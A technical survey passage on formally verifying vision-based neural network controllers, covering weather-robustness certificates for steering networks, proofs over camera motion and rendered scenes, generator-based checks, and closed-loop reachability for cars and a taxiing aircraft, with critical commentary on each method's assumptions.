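At each pose p, the verifier bounds the deviation Δ_p(s), which is the steering for the blended image minus the steering for the clear one. It divides the range of s into 16 parts and uses linear bound propagation on each. More elaborate bounds took far longer and gained almost nothing. The number of parts did matter, since with only four, one bound exceeded the tolerance by 7%.

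The criterion then averages the deviations over all P poses of the lap. A network receives a certificate for a condition if

|Δ₁(s₁) + … + Δ_P(s_P)| / P ≤ 0.0120

for every choice of the strengths s₁ to s_P. The limit of 0.0120 is the tolerance derived from lane width, about 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. The strength may differ from pose to pose, so fog could be thick at one pose and absent at the next.

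Ghalan and colleagues first tested the worst frame instead of the average. That test rejected networks that drove cleanly, and no choice of limit fixed the problem.

The arterial lap has 133 poses. The deviation at one pose does not depend on the strength at another, so the largest possible average deviation is the average of the largest deviations at each pose. The verifier therefore needs only 133 × 16 = 2,128 sets of bounds, although Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each pose would give 10^133 combinations, too many to drive or sample. Someone sampling ten strengths at each pose could find the worst sampled combination with 1,330 runs of the network. The advantage of the bounds over sampling is that they also cover every strength between the samples.

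### Which verdicts matched the drives?

Four networks under four conditions make 16 test cases. The four clear-weather certificates are vacuous, as Ghalan and colleagues note, because the deviation of a clear image from itself is always zero. The other 12 cases compare a real calculation with three laps of driving at full strength. The car's centre may be at most 0.668 metres from the centre of the lane:

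| Road | Network | Condition | Stayed in lane | Largest distance from lane centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | fog | yes | 0.40 m | yes |
| Highway | clear-trained | night | no | over the limit | no |
| Highway | clear-trained | low sun | no | over the limit | no |
| Highway | mixed-trained | fog | yes | 0.11 m | yes |
| Highway | mixed-trained | night | yes | 0.26 m | yes |
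| Highway | mixed-trained | low sun | yes | 0.16 m | yes |
| Arterial | clear-trained | fog | no | over the limit | no |
| Arterial | clear-trained | night | no | over the limit | no |
| Arterial | clear-trained | low sun | no | over the limit | no |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | fog | yes | 0.59 m | no |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | night | yes | 0.30 m | no |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | low sun | yes | 0.67 m | yes |

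The verdict matches the outcome of the drive in all six highway cases and in four of the six on the arterial road. In the other two, the car drove safely but the network received no certificate, so no network was certified for a condition in which its car left the lane. Verifying each case took a few minutes on a GPU, about as long as driving it in the simulator.

The last row is nearly a dangerous mismatch. With low sun, the mixed-trained network received a certificate even though it used all the room in its lane, to within the rounding of the published figures. Low sun is the strongest disturbance on this road because the surrounding terrain shades the whole road while the headlights stay off.

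The certificate limits only the additional deviation that the disturbance causes. In clear weather this network already strays up to 0.40 metres from the lane centre. If the two errors occurred at the same place and in the same direction, the disturbance could safely add only 0.27 metres, about 41 per cent of the tolerance.

### Did the failures lie between the tested strengths?

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. In fog, its average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength (s = 1) but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 times at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The network would therefore have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases and could be found only by using the bounds over the whole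 range.

The calculation shows that a network can deviate more at an intermediate strength than at either end of the range, but it does not explain why the car left its lane. The certificate failed because of images at intermediate strengths, which the simulator never used. It applied the full disturbance on every lap. At full strength the average deviation was well within the tolerance, so the criterion would have accepted the images on which the car failed.

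The clear-trained network's low-sun result on the highway appears similar. Its average deviation stayed within the tolerance at each individual strength, yet the car left its lane. So the criterion missed the actual failure in apparently three of the five unsafe cases, and classified them correctly only because it also covers other strengths. The matches in the table are therefore weaker evidence for the criterion than they first appear.

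The fog result of 1.01 is also only just over the limit. If Ghalan and colleagues had set T, the assumed duration of a steering error, to 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the deviation at s = 0.41 would have been within the limit. The low-sun result of 1.87 is more robust, because with T = 1.5 seconds it would be about 1.23, which is still over the limit. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, which would test their explanation directly.

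### Why two safe drives got no certificate

The mixed-trained network on the arterial road drove safely in fog and at night but received no certificate for either, because it violates the property in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues found strengths for each condition, one per pose, at which the network's average deviation reaches 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. No sound verifier could therefore prove the property, however tight its bounds.

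However, they are not counterexamples to safe driving in the simulator. A simulated lap has the same strength of fog everywhere, and no single strength that Ghalan and colleagues tried took the average outside the tolerance. In their worst case, the strength varies from pose to pose so that every deviation pushes the car in the same direction. Patchy fog or light from a row of street lamps can change quickly along a real road, but is unlikely to match the network's weaknesses so exactly.

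A weaker property, with one strength for the entire lap, would match the drives better. To check it, the verifier could average the bounds over all poses for each of the 16 parts of the range, then take the worst average. This needs no new bounds, because it combines those for the same 2,128 sets in a different order. It might certify both conditions if the bounds are tight enough.

The two refusals also depend on T, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted on the highway. With T = 1.5 seconds, the two counterexamples would reach only 0.78 and 0.80 times the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues report no test of other values of T for the arterial road.

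### What the lap average can hide

An average over a whole lap can stay small even if the steering is badly wrong for a short time. Suppose the deviation is ten times the tolerance at two successive poses and zero everywhere else. The average over 133 poses is then 2 × 10/133 ≈ 0.15 times the tolerance, well within the limit.

The two poses are 1.6 seconds apart, because the verifier checks only every eighth image and the network steers five times per second. If the error persists between them, the bicycle model gives a sideways movement of

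0.668 × 10 × (1.6/1.85)² ≈ 5 metres,

which is more than the width of a lane. The car would cross the lane marking after about 0.6 seconds.

The same sum determines what the certificate guarantees for any two poses. The other 131 poses can have s = 0, which makes their deviations zero, so the remaining two deviations can average as much as 133/2 = 66.5 times the tolerance, or 56 degrees at the front wheels. On a longer lap, the guarantee for two poses would be even weaker for the same car and bend.

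Averaging over short stretches of road would be stricter. The tolerance formula assumes an error that lasts for 1.85 seconds, so the verifier could average over every stretch of that length. An error at the start of a stretch moves the car further than a later one, and up to twice as far as a steady error with the same average, so the limit would have to be halved. The verifier would also have to check every image instead of one in eight, which at the reported speed would increase the time per test case from a few minutes to perhaps half an hour. Such a test might reject some networks that drive safely, as the worst-frame test did, but it could not miss an error lasting several seconds.

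### One speed, two roads and blended fog

All of these results apply to a car travelling at 20 miles per hour, even on the highway, and a faster car would have a smaller tolerance. The networks controlled only the steering, and their only sensor was the camera.

The results also apply only to four particular networks. Ghalan and colleagues produced another 16 mixed-trained networks for the arterial road, in two sizes with eight random starting points each. None of the 16 passed when tested over 83 laps against a stricter limit than the one in the table. Even the large network that the small ones were trained to imitate used 70 to 77 per cent of the available room in fog. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the road makes fog harder to handle there, since neither network size nor image resolution explains the difference. Its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45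 to 63 on the highway. Their conclusion is plausible, but two roads are too few to identify which feature of the road matters.

The blended images may also differ from real weather. In the standard model of fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose thick fog leaves 63 per cent of the contrast at 10 metres and 1 per cent at 100 metres. Fog half as dense would leave 79 and 10 per cent at those distances, but a blend halfway between the clear and foggy images leaves 82 and 51 per cent. A bend 100 metres away therefore has five times as much contrast in the blend as in the half-dense fog. With low sun, real shadows move as the sun sinks, while a blend fades one fixed set of shadows into another.

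A certificate for all blends therefore does not cover all lighter fogs, and the failure at s = 0.41 may occur on an image that no fog would produce. A blend that looks like fog may not affect steering as fog would, since the abandoned fog formula produced convincing pictures but the wrong steering. Ghalan and colleagues checked the two ends of each blend against the simulator but do not report comparing an intermediate blend with fog of intermediate density.

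## Can the proofs cover camera motion and changed scenes?

The rotations, shifts and brightness changes treated so far rearrange the pixels of an existing photograph or rescale their values. Moving the camera, however, can reveal parts of the scene that the original photograph does not show.

### Depth and hidden surfaces

In the usual pinhole camera model, an object X metres to the right of the viewing axis and Z metres ahead appears f · X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves d metres to the right, the object shifts f · d/Z pixels to the left. With f = 100, moving the camera half a metre shifts a tree trunk 5 metres away by 10 pixels, but a house 50 metres away by only 1 pixel. No rotation, shift or scaling of the photograph can reproduce this, because how far each object moves depends on its depth Z, which a photograph does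 not record.

The trunk also moves 9 pixels relative to the house, uncovering a strip of wall up to 9 pixels wide. The original picture doesn't determine what that strip looks like, so T(x; c) is undefined for camera motion without more information about the scene.

### One matrix for a flat scene

The least information that will do is that the scene is flat, like a road surface or a traffic sign. The depth at each pixel then follows from the camera's position relative to the plane. Durand and colleagues use this to extend pixel bounds from rotated pictures to moving cameras. A change of camera position and direction (together called the pose) gives a 3 × 3 matrix

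H = K · (R − t nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹,

where K holds the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t describes its movement, n is the direction perpendicular to the plane and d is the distance to the plane. To find where a pixel (u, v) goes, the program multiplies H by (u, v, 1) and divides the first two results by the third. This division produces perspective, and the whole map is called a homography.

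For yaw, the formula has a simple form. Measure pixel positions from the image centre, and let α be the angle between a pixel's line of sight and the viewing axis, so that u = f · tan α. After a yaw of ψ, the pixel takes its value from

u₀ = f · tan(α + ψ), v₀ = v · cos α / cos(α + ψ).

With f = 100 and a yaw of 5 degrees, the central pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels to its right. A pixel 50 to the right of the centre takes its value from a point 11.4 pixels to its right, and the picture there also changes in height by 5 per cent. A sideways shift would move both pixels by the same amount.

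The verifier next needs a limit on how fast each pixel's brightness can change. In this example the source point moves by at most f/cos²(α + ψ) pixels per radian, or 2.4 pixels per degree for the pixel at 50. If neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by at most 0.5, this sideways movement changes the pixel's brightness by at most 1.2 per degree, and vertical movement adds a similar but smaller term. The sum is a valid Lipschitz constant, which Durand and colleagues use to correct sampled lines until they enclose the pixel's true curve, as Batten and colleagues did for flat rotations.

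The limit fails when α + ψ is 90 degrees, because the divisor is then zero. In their images this takes a yaw of at least 72 degrees, far beyond the ranges they verify.

If the camera only rotates, the scene does not have to be flat. The camera's centre stays in place, so t = 0 and the term containing the plane disappears. Each line of sight still meets the same object first, and the rotation only changes which pixel that line reaches. The yaw formula is therefore exact for trees, cars and houses at any distance, except at the image border. In a 100-pixel-wide image, a yaw of 5 degrees brings in about 10 columns that the original did not contain, and the program usually fills them with black.

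However, the rotation formula leaves out the camera's sideways movement, which happens because a car does not turn about its camera. If the camera is 2 metres ahead of the rear axle, a 5-degree change of heading about that axle also moves the camera 17 centimetres sideways. With f = 100, this shifts a tree trunk 5 metres away by a further 3.5 pixels.

When the camera moves, the flat-scene assumption distorts upright objects. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and moves 10 centimetres to the right, and a pole stands 10 metres ahead. The whole pole should shift 1 pixel to the left in the image. The homography for the road plane instead shifts the pole's foot 1 pixel to the left, leaves the part at camera height in place, and shifts the part at 2.4 metres 1 pixel to the right, because it treats the pole as if it were painted on the road. A proof based on the transformed image applies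 to lane markings but not to the objects beside them.

### Competition networks and a runway classifier

Durand and colleagues report that their method runs in up to 89 per cent less time than Batten's piecewise linear method and gives bounds up to 7 per cent tighter, though not in the same setting. They compared the methods on ordinary image rotations because Batten's cannot handle perspective. For 5-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, the average time fell from 910 to 99 seconds per image, but the bounds were only 1 per cent tighter. For 20 degrees, the bounds were 7 per cent tighter and the time fell by 40 per cent.

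They then tested networks from the VNN-COMP verification contest on 100 images from each of three collections, including German traffic signs:

| Camera motion | Range | Effect on the picture | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified | Traffic signs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0° to 5° | perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
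| Forward | 0 to 1 m | perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | shear | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | vertical stretch | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses to camera motion. Some of this weakness is expected, because a yaw of 5 degrees shifts an MNIST digit by about 4 pixels in a 28-pixel-wide image, and ordinary networks often fail under a shift of that size. The shift is this large because a smallest critical angle of 72 degrees puts the image edge about 18 degrees from the viewing axis.

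The low shares also reflect how the checks were run, not just the networks. On the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 checks in that column, about 30 per cent, ran out of time. As with shears, some of VENUS's counterexamples may be images that no camera motion produces. Each check also covered the full range at once. On MNIST, narrowing the yaw range from 5 degrees to 1 degree raises the certified share from 25 to 76 per cent. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range, and Super-DeepG's results for flat rotations suggest that this could raise the shares considerably.

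The movement rows also fit signs and digits poorly. The sideways test shears the picture, which is how flat ground appears to change when the camera moves sideways. A traffic sign facing the camera would shift without shearing, so the test treats each sign as a picture lying on the road. For digits, the "1 metre" is arbitrary because its effect depends on the camera's height above the plane, which an MNIST image doesn't have. The rotation rows avoid both problems.

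Black borders account for little of the weakness. Filling the missing areas with reflected image content instead of black raised the CIFAR-10 share from 34 to 42 per cent for yaws of up to 2.5 degrees, but only from 7 to 9 per cent for 5 degrees, and left the traffic-sign results unchanged.

The last test used a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible to a landing aircraft and that had not been trained for robustness. Durand and colleagues certified 16 per cent of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. The first figure is strikingly low for such a small movement. At a height of 100 metres, moving 10 centimetres sideways shifts a point on the ground by a thousandth of its distance below the horizon in the image, which is less than one pixel in most pictures. Either the classifier is extremely fragile or the bounds are too loose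 for it, and a search for actual failures would help to tell which.

### Voting over camera positions

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) allows scenes of any shape, but its guarantee is statistical. The method starts from a dense cloud of coloured points measured throughout a room. To compute the view from a new camera pose, it projects every point onto the image and, where several land on the same pixel, keeps the nearest. This handles depth and occlusion, and it fills in newly visible surfaces if the cloud contains them.

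Their smoothed classifier averages the network's class probabilities over many views from randomly displaced cameras. The proof is the same one Fischer and colleagues used for brightness. Moving the camera forward by 3 centimetres and then by 5 gives exactly the same view as moving it by 8, because the program computes each view afresh from the point cloud. No interpolation error builds up, so the method does not need the second vote over pixel noise that rotated photographs require.

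Hu and colleagues set the standard deviation of the random motion equal to the range they wanted to certify. The average probability of the winning class must then be at least Φ(1), or 84 per cent, if all the rest goes to one rival. They used 1,000 views and 99 per cent confidence for each of 120 test images, which show 20 kinds of object in the simulated room behind the MetaRoom benchmark. These are the results for ResNet-50 networks trained on moved views:

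| Camera motion | Range | Correct without motion | Correct at 100 sampled positions | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

For forward motion, the last two columns differ by a single image, so a better proof technique could hardly have certified more.

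Each row covers motion along or about one axis. As stated, the theorem also covers a rotation about a fixed axis combined with movement, by adding up the angles and distances separately. That step looks doubtful, because a robot that turns right and then drives a metre forward ends up in a different place from one that drives forward and then turns. Distances add up in this way only if the camera moves along the axis of rotation or does not rotate.

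The larger practical difficulty is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which averages over many views. A car has one photograph from one position, so it would need a point cloud of the street to compute the others. Hu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with a camera on its hand, using 10 views per vote and no certificates. The smoothed network stayed correct at all ten tested displacements for at most 4 more of the 114 test poses than the ordinary network did, depending on the direction of motion.

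A later paper, *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024), reduces the computation needed. Its method adds the noise to pixels instead of camera positions, divides the range of motion into cells and bounds the projection error within them. The paper reports certified accuracy of about 80 per cent with 30 per cent of the projected images. One version needs only the point cloud from a single frame, although a cloud measured from one position lacks points for hidden areas, such as those behind the tree trunk.

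*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* uses a deterministic proof instead of the vote. It divides the range of motion finely enough to compute linear bounds on every pixel, then passes those bounds to an ordinary verifier. The reported savings in computing time over smoothing are limited to small ranges of motion. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a related but simpler method, and its ranges are about 10,000 times smaller than the 10 centimetres and 2.5 degrees in Hu's results.

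All these studies concern classifiers. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing a numerical output into steps so that smoothing can treat it as a set of classes. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends the work on camera shifts to the actions of robots that steer by sight, again with a probabilistic guarantee.

### Bounds on every rendered image

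A renderer, the program that draws a picture from a 3D model, is a chain of calculations, so a verifier can compute bounds through it. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splats. A splat scene is made of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs, and a program fits their positions, shapes and colours to photographs of a real place. The paper's tool, AbstractSplat, computes limits on how dark or bright each pixel can be across a range of camera poses.

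The renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates its opacity at each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Linear bound propagation, the method that verifiers use for networks, handles the first two steps. The opacity depends on the inverse of a matrix that describes the blob's shape, and ordinary bounds on an inverse become very loose when the matrix is close to having no inverse. AbstractSplat approximates the inverse around the middle of the range of possible matrices and adds a proven limit on the error.

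Blending causes trouble when the order of the blobs depends on the camera's position. If several blobs of different colours could each be in front, merging all the orders can allow a white pixel that no camera would see. AbstractSplat avoids sorting by writing the colour as

Σ aᵢ cᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · sᵢⱼ),

where aᵢ and cᵢ are the opacity and colour of blob i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 if not. When the order of two blobs is uncertain, only their own s can take either value, and the comparisons between all other pairs stay as they were.

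AbstractSplat handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and covers movement and rotation of the camera. The only earlier method of this kind, for scenes built from triangles, covered movement alone and ran 2 to 14 times slower. AbstractSplat also treats the blobs' positions and colours as ranges, so it can cover changes to the scene, such as an object that might stand anywhere within a metre. The blends of simulator images that Ghalan and colleagues verified cannot cover such changes, because a blend fades an object out in one place and in at another instead of moving it.

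In a later paper, also called *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass such bounds on to neural networks to find the camera poses and scenes for which a classifier, or a network that estimates the camera's pose, reliably gives the correct output. A steering network could be checked in the same way, by requiring its steering to change as prescribed for each pose.

These guarantees are sound for the model of the scene, which differs from the real street wherever the photographs were blurred or missed a surface. Each blob also has one fixed colour in this version, so the proof doesn't cover reflections that shift across a wet road as the car moves.

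### Learned image generators

For many changes, nobody has a formula or a scene model. A verifier can instead use a generator, a network trained to produce images from a short list of numbers called a code. The verifier places the generator in front of the steering network and treats the code as the input, just as Semantify-NN does with its exact layers for brightness.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, call their version SEVIN. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a code and a decoder D turns the code back into an image. Their images come from the driving simulator CARLA and have 80 by 64 pixels, so 8 numbers stand in for 5,120. The method has three steps:

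1. It collects the codes of images that call for similar steering, for example between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. It takes the convex hull of these codes, which is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them, and can enlarge it slightly.
3. The verifier α,β-CROWN checks that the steering network F satisfies 0.1 ≤ F(D(z)) ≤ 0.4 for every code z in the region.

Parameshwaran and Wang checked two networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, against five requirements. Two concern only the direction of steering and three give a range. Both networks met all five on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second. For changed brightness and motion blur, they trained new autoencoders on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. In their table, 45 of these 50 checks succeeded. Four of the five failures came under changed brightness, two of them when it varied between 50 and 150 per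 cent. In the text, however, they report further failures under blur that the table lists as successes, so the blur results are uncertain.

The proofs cover every image that the decoder produces from the region, including infinitely many that are in no data set, but they do not cover camera images. To connect the two, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its decoded copy changes the steering by at most a small ε, and they aim for about 1 per cent. They can measure ε on recorded images, but the verifier does not prove that the bound holds for new ones.

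They also claim that every code in a region decodes to an image whose correct steering is in the stated range. They infer this from each code being a weighted average of codes with this property, but averaging doesn't always preserve the property. Suppose the code is a single number z and the correct steering is z². The correct steering is then 1 for the codes −1 and 1, but 0 for the code 0 between them. A controller that always steers correctly would therefore fail the check.

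The paper is also inconsistent about which images belong to a region. The printed formula uses the controller's own steering, but the text refers to the steering recorded in the simulator. If the program follows the formula, a controller that steers wrongly gets regions that match its errors.

This property gives one steering range for a whole group of images. It also isn't an invariance property, because it does not compare a darkened image with its original, so steering can move anywhere within a range 0.3 wide. If SEVIN's steering uses the same scale as the simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues, that is 25 times their lane-width tolerance of 0.0120.

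SEVIN's short running times also call for caution. Checking brightness directly on the pixels took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, about 7 to 11 times as long as SEVIN, but that check covered norm balls around recorded images, which are a different set from the one SEVIN checked.

Generators can also reproduce damage to the image itself. One example is *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* by Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2023), which Durand and colleagues list among work on changes that norm balls do not capture. A proof of this kind covers only the corruptions that the generator can produce, so it excludes any kind of blur that the generator has not learned to reproduce.

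### Learned detectors for the input condition

A learned component can also recognise images instead of producing them. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that an Audi driving network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small detector for it. The detector reads the activations in one of the driving network's last layers, so the two networks share every layer up to that one.

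The verifier then looks for activations that make the detector report a right-hand bend while the driving network suggests steering far left. It only has to analyse the last layers, so the problem stays small even when the whole network has millions of units. If it allowed all possible activations, it would find counterexamples that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each unit on the training images, and in some cases of the difference between neighbouring units, and searched only within these limits. In the car, a monitor must raise a warning whenever an activation falls outside them.

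With these limits they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, which would also take the car off the road. They suspect that this proof failed because of a limitation of the network itself. The detector failed for other conditions. It recognised vehicles in neighbouring lanes little better than chance, probably because the last layers discard information that the output does not need.

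Unlike SEVIN, this method covers real camera images, because the proof applies to any image whose activations stay within the limits. But the proof assumes that the detector is right about every possible image, so it doesn't cover a right-hand bend that the detector misses. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a right-hand bend the detector misses. If a tenth of all frames show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 2 per cent of those, γ is 0.2 per cent. At 30 frames per second, an hour of driving would then include 216 frames of right-hand bends for which the proof gives no guarantee.

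## Does a proof about single frames show that the car stays in its lane?

A proof about single frames does not show that the car stays in its lane. A t-safe network steers almost the same way for a foggy frame as for the clear version, but the car's position depends on the combined effect of hundreds of successive steering commands.

### Small errors that persist and large ones that pass

The simulated car from the lane-width calculation has 0.668 metres of room on each side and a tolerance of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. Suppose fog shifts the steering angle 0.4 degrees to the left in every frame, which is less than half the tolerance. If the network never corrected the drift, the car would cross the lane marking after 2.7 seconds, according to the bicycle model.

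A useful network does steer back as the car drifts. If it turns the wheels back by 0.5 degrees for every metre off centre, the correction balances the fog's effect at 0.8 metres, so the car settles with its side over the marking. At 1 degree per metre, the car settles at 0.4 metres, safely inside the lane. Both networks can satisfy the same t-safety property, because that property does not involve how strongly the network steers back.

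A network can also violate the property without putting the car in danger. Suppose a network steers 30 times per second, and a single frame produces an error of 5 degrees, six times the tolerance. This turns the car by half a degree. Even if the network doesn't react for the next 1.85 seconds, the car moves only 14 centimetres sideways.

The lap average of Ghalan and colleagues allows such a frame, but it uses images from fixed positions along the road. If the car drifts, its camera records the road from other positions, where the network may not have been checked. If the network were t-safe for every image the car could encounter, an engineer could treat fog as a steering disturbance of at most t and calculate whether the clear-weather controller withstands it. To find out which images those are, the engineer would have to track where the car goes.

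### How a verifier follows the car

Closed-loop verification describes the vehicle by a few numbers, its state, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading. It then works forward in time:

1. The verifier starts with a set of states, for example all cars within 20 centimetres of the centre and 1 degree of the right heading.
2. It bounds every image that the camera could produce from these states.
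3. It bounds every steering command that the network could give for these images.
4. It uses the equations of motion to enclose every state that the vehicle could reach by the next time step.
5. It repeats the process from this new set.

If none of the sets touches the lane marking, no car that starts in the first set leaves its lane during the period. This requirement needs no steering tolerance, because the lane sets the limit. The second step can include lighting changes as additional images for each state.

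Each new set must contain every state the car could reach, so any overestimate carries over to the next step. Suppose a controller removes half of the car's offset at every step. Offsets between −1 and 1 metre then shrink to between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the correction separately from the offset uses only the correction's range, −0.5 to 0.5 metres, so it must allow for corrections in the wrong direction. Its limit on the offset grows to 1.5 metres after one step and 7.6 after five, while the true limit falls to 0.03 after five.

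Splitting the states into cells 0.1 metres wide helps a lot. From the cell between 0.9 and 1, the correction is between 0.45 and 0.5, so the next offset is at most 0.55. If the verifier rounds this up to whole cells, its limits for successive steps are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 metres, and then they stop shrinking. Since the set of possible offsets no longer changes, the car can never leave it, so a finite calculation has proved a limit for all later times. This is called an invariant set, a term unrelated to invariance to image changes.

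In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) distinguish two sources of looseness. One-step error comes from ignoring how the command depends on the state, and multi-step error comes from repeatedly rounding to whole cells. They reduce one-step error by analysing the controller and the equations of motion together, which would lower the final limit in the example to 0.1 metres. They reduce multi-step error by joining several time steps into one large network and rounding only at the end.

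### Keeping an aircraft on a runway

The second step needs a formula that gives the camera image from the car's position, and no such formula exists for a real road. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Earlier work on single images also placed a generator in front of the network, but here the verifier uses the generator at every step.

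The controller steers a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, of a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. They trained a simpler, fully connected network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original. The controller is also fully connected, so the result is not about a convolutional network.

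The proof divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and bounds the steering for each. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres either side of the centre, if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

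Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis from the same starting states. With the original method, the set stopped shrinking at 661 cells. Analysing the controller and the motion together reduced it to 383 cells, and joining two time steps reduced it to 240. The aircraft and its controller were the same each time, so loose bounds accounted for at least 421 of the 661 cells. Cai and colleagues report that the original method takes 22 seconds to reach its final set, while the other paper reports 16.

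These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image lies from the nearest one the generator can make. The largest mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This measurement is useful for comparing generators, but it uses the simulator images that trained the generator, so it gives little evidence of how closely the generator can match images from a real camera or another runway. The researchers also restricted the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the full range.

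### Why frequent control is hard to verify

Cai and colleagues also analysed a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. Its controller has convolutional layers and acts 20 times per second. A GAN again replaces the camera. The states are distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 100 × 100 cells.

When they analysed one time step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A slow car at the near edge of its cell moves into the next cell, and rounding then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including at the near edge again. After 99 steps, or five seconds, the computed set has crossed all 60 metres, although a car at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 metres in that time. Rounding can also restore the speed the car has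 lost, because the car slows by less than one speed cell per step unless it brakes hard.

Joining three steps proved 2,669 cells safe. Reducing the control rate to 10 times per second cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and reducing it to 5 times per second left 3.5 per cent undecided. The slower controllers brake slightly worse but are easier to verify, because the car moves further in each step relative to the cell size.

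In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled the remaining cells at the original rate. Their verifier follows the car forwards for part of the time, then works backwards from a collision to find the states that could still lead to one, and checks that the car cannot be in any of them. The backward calculation decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they proved safe.

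| Images and camera model | Analysis | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if a simulation from at least one of its states ends in a collision. No controller could prevent most of these collisions. Full braking in the released model slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so in about 32 per cent of the starting states the car is too close and too fast to stop in time.

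The last row uses a different image generator, which Akinwande and colleagues call a stochastic world model. Its extra inputs stand for physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. A GAN's inputs have no such meaning, so an engineer cannot tell how much darkness a proof over them covers. The world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, and it reproduces unseen simulator images better, scoring 0.823 to the GAN's 0.489 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

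The colour result required a simpler controller. The released version uses attention layers, which weigh every part of the image against every other and are hard to bound. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replaced the part that estimates distance with a convolutional network. In about 10 GPU-hours they could prove 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

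### A camera model without variation

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the extra inputs, so that each state produces exactly one image. They tested controllers with two convolutional layers on a braking car and three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

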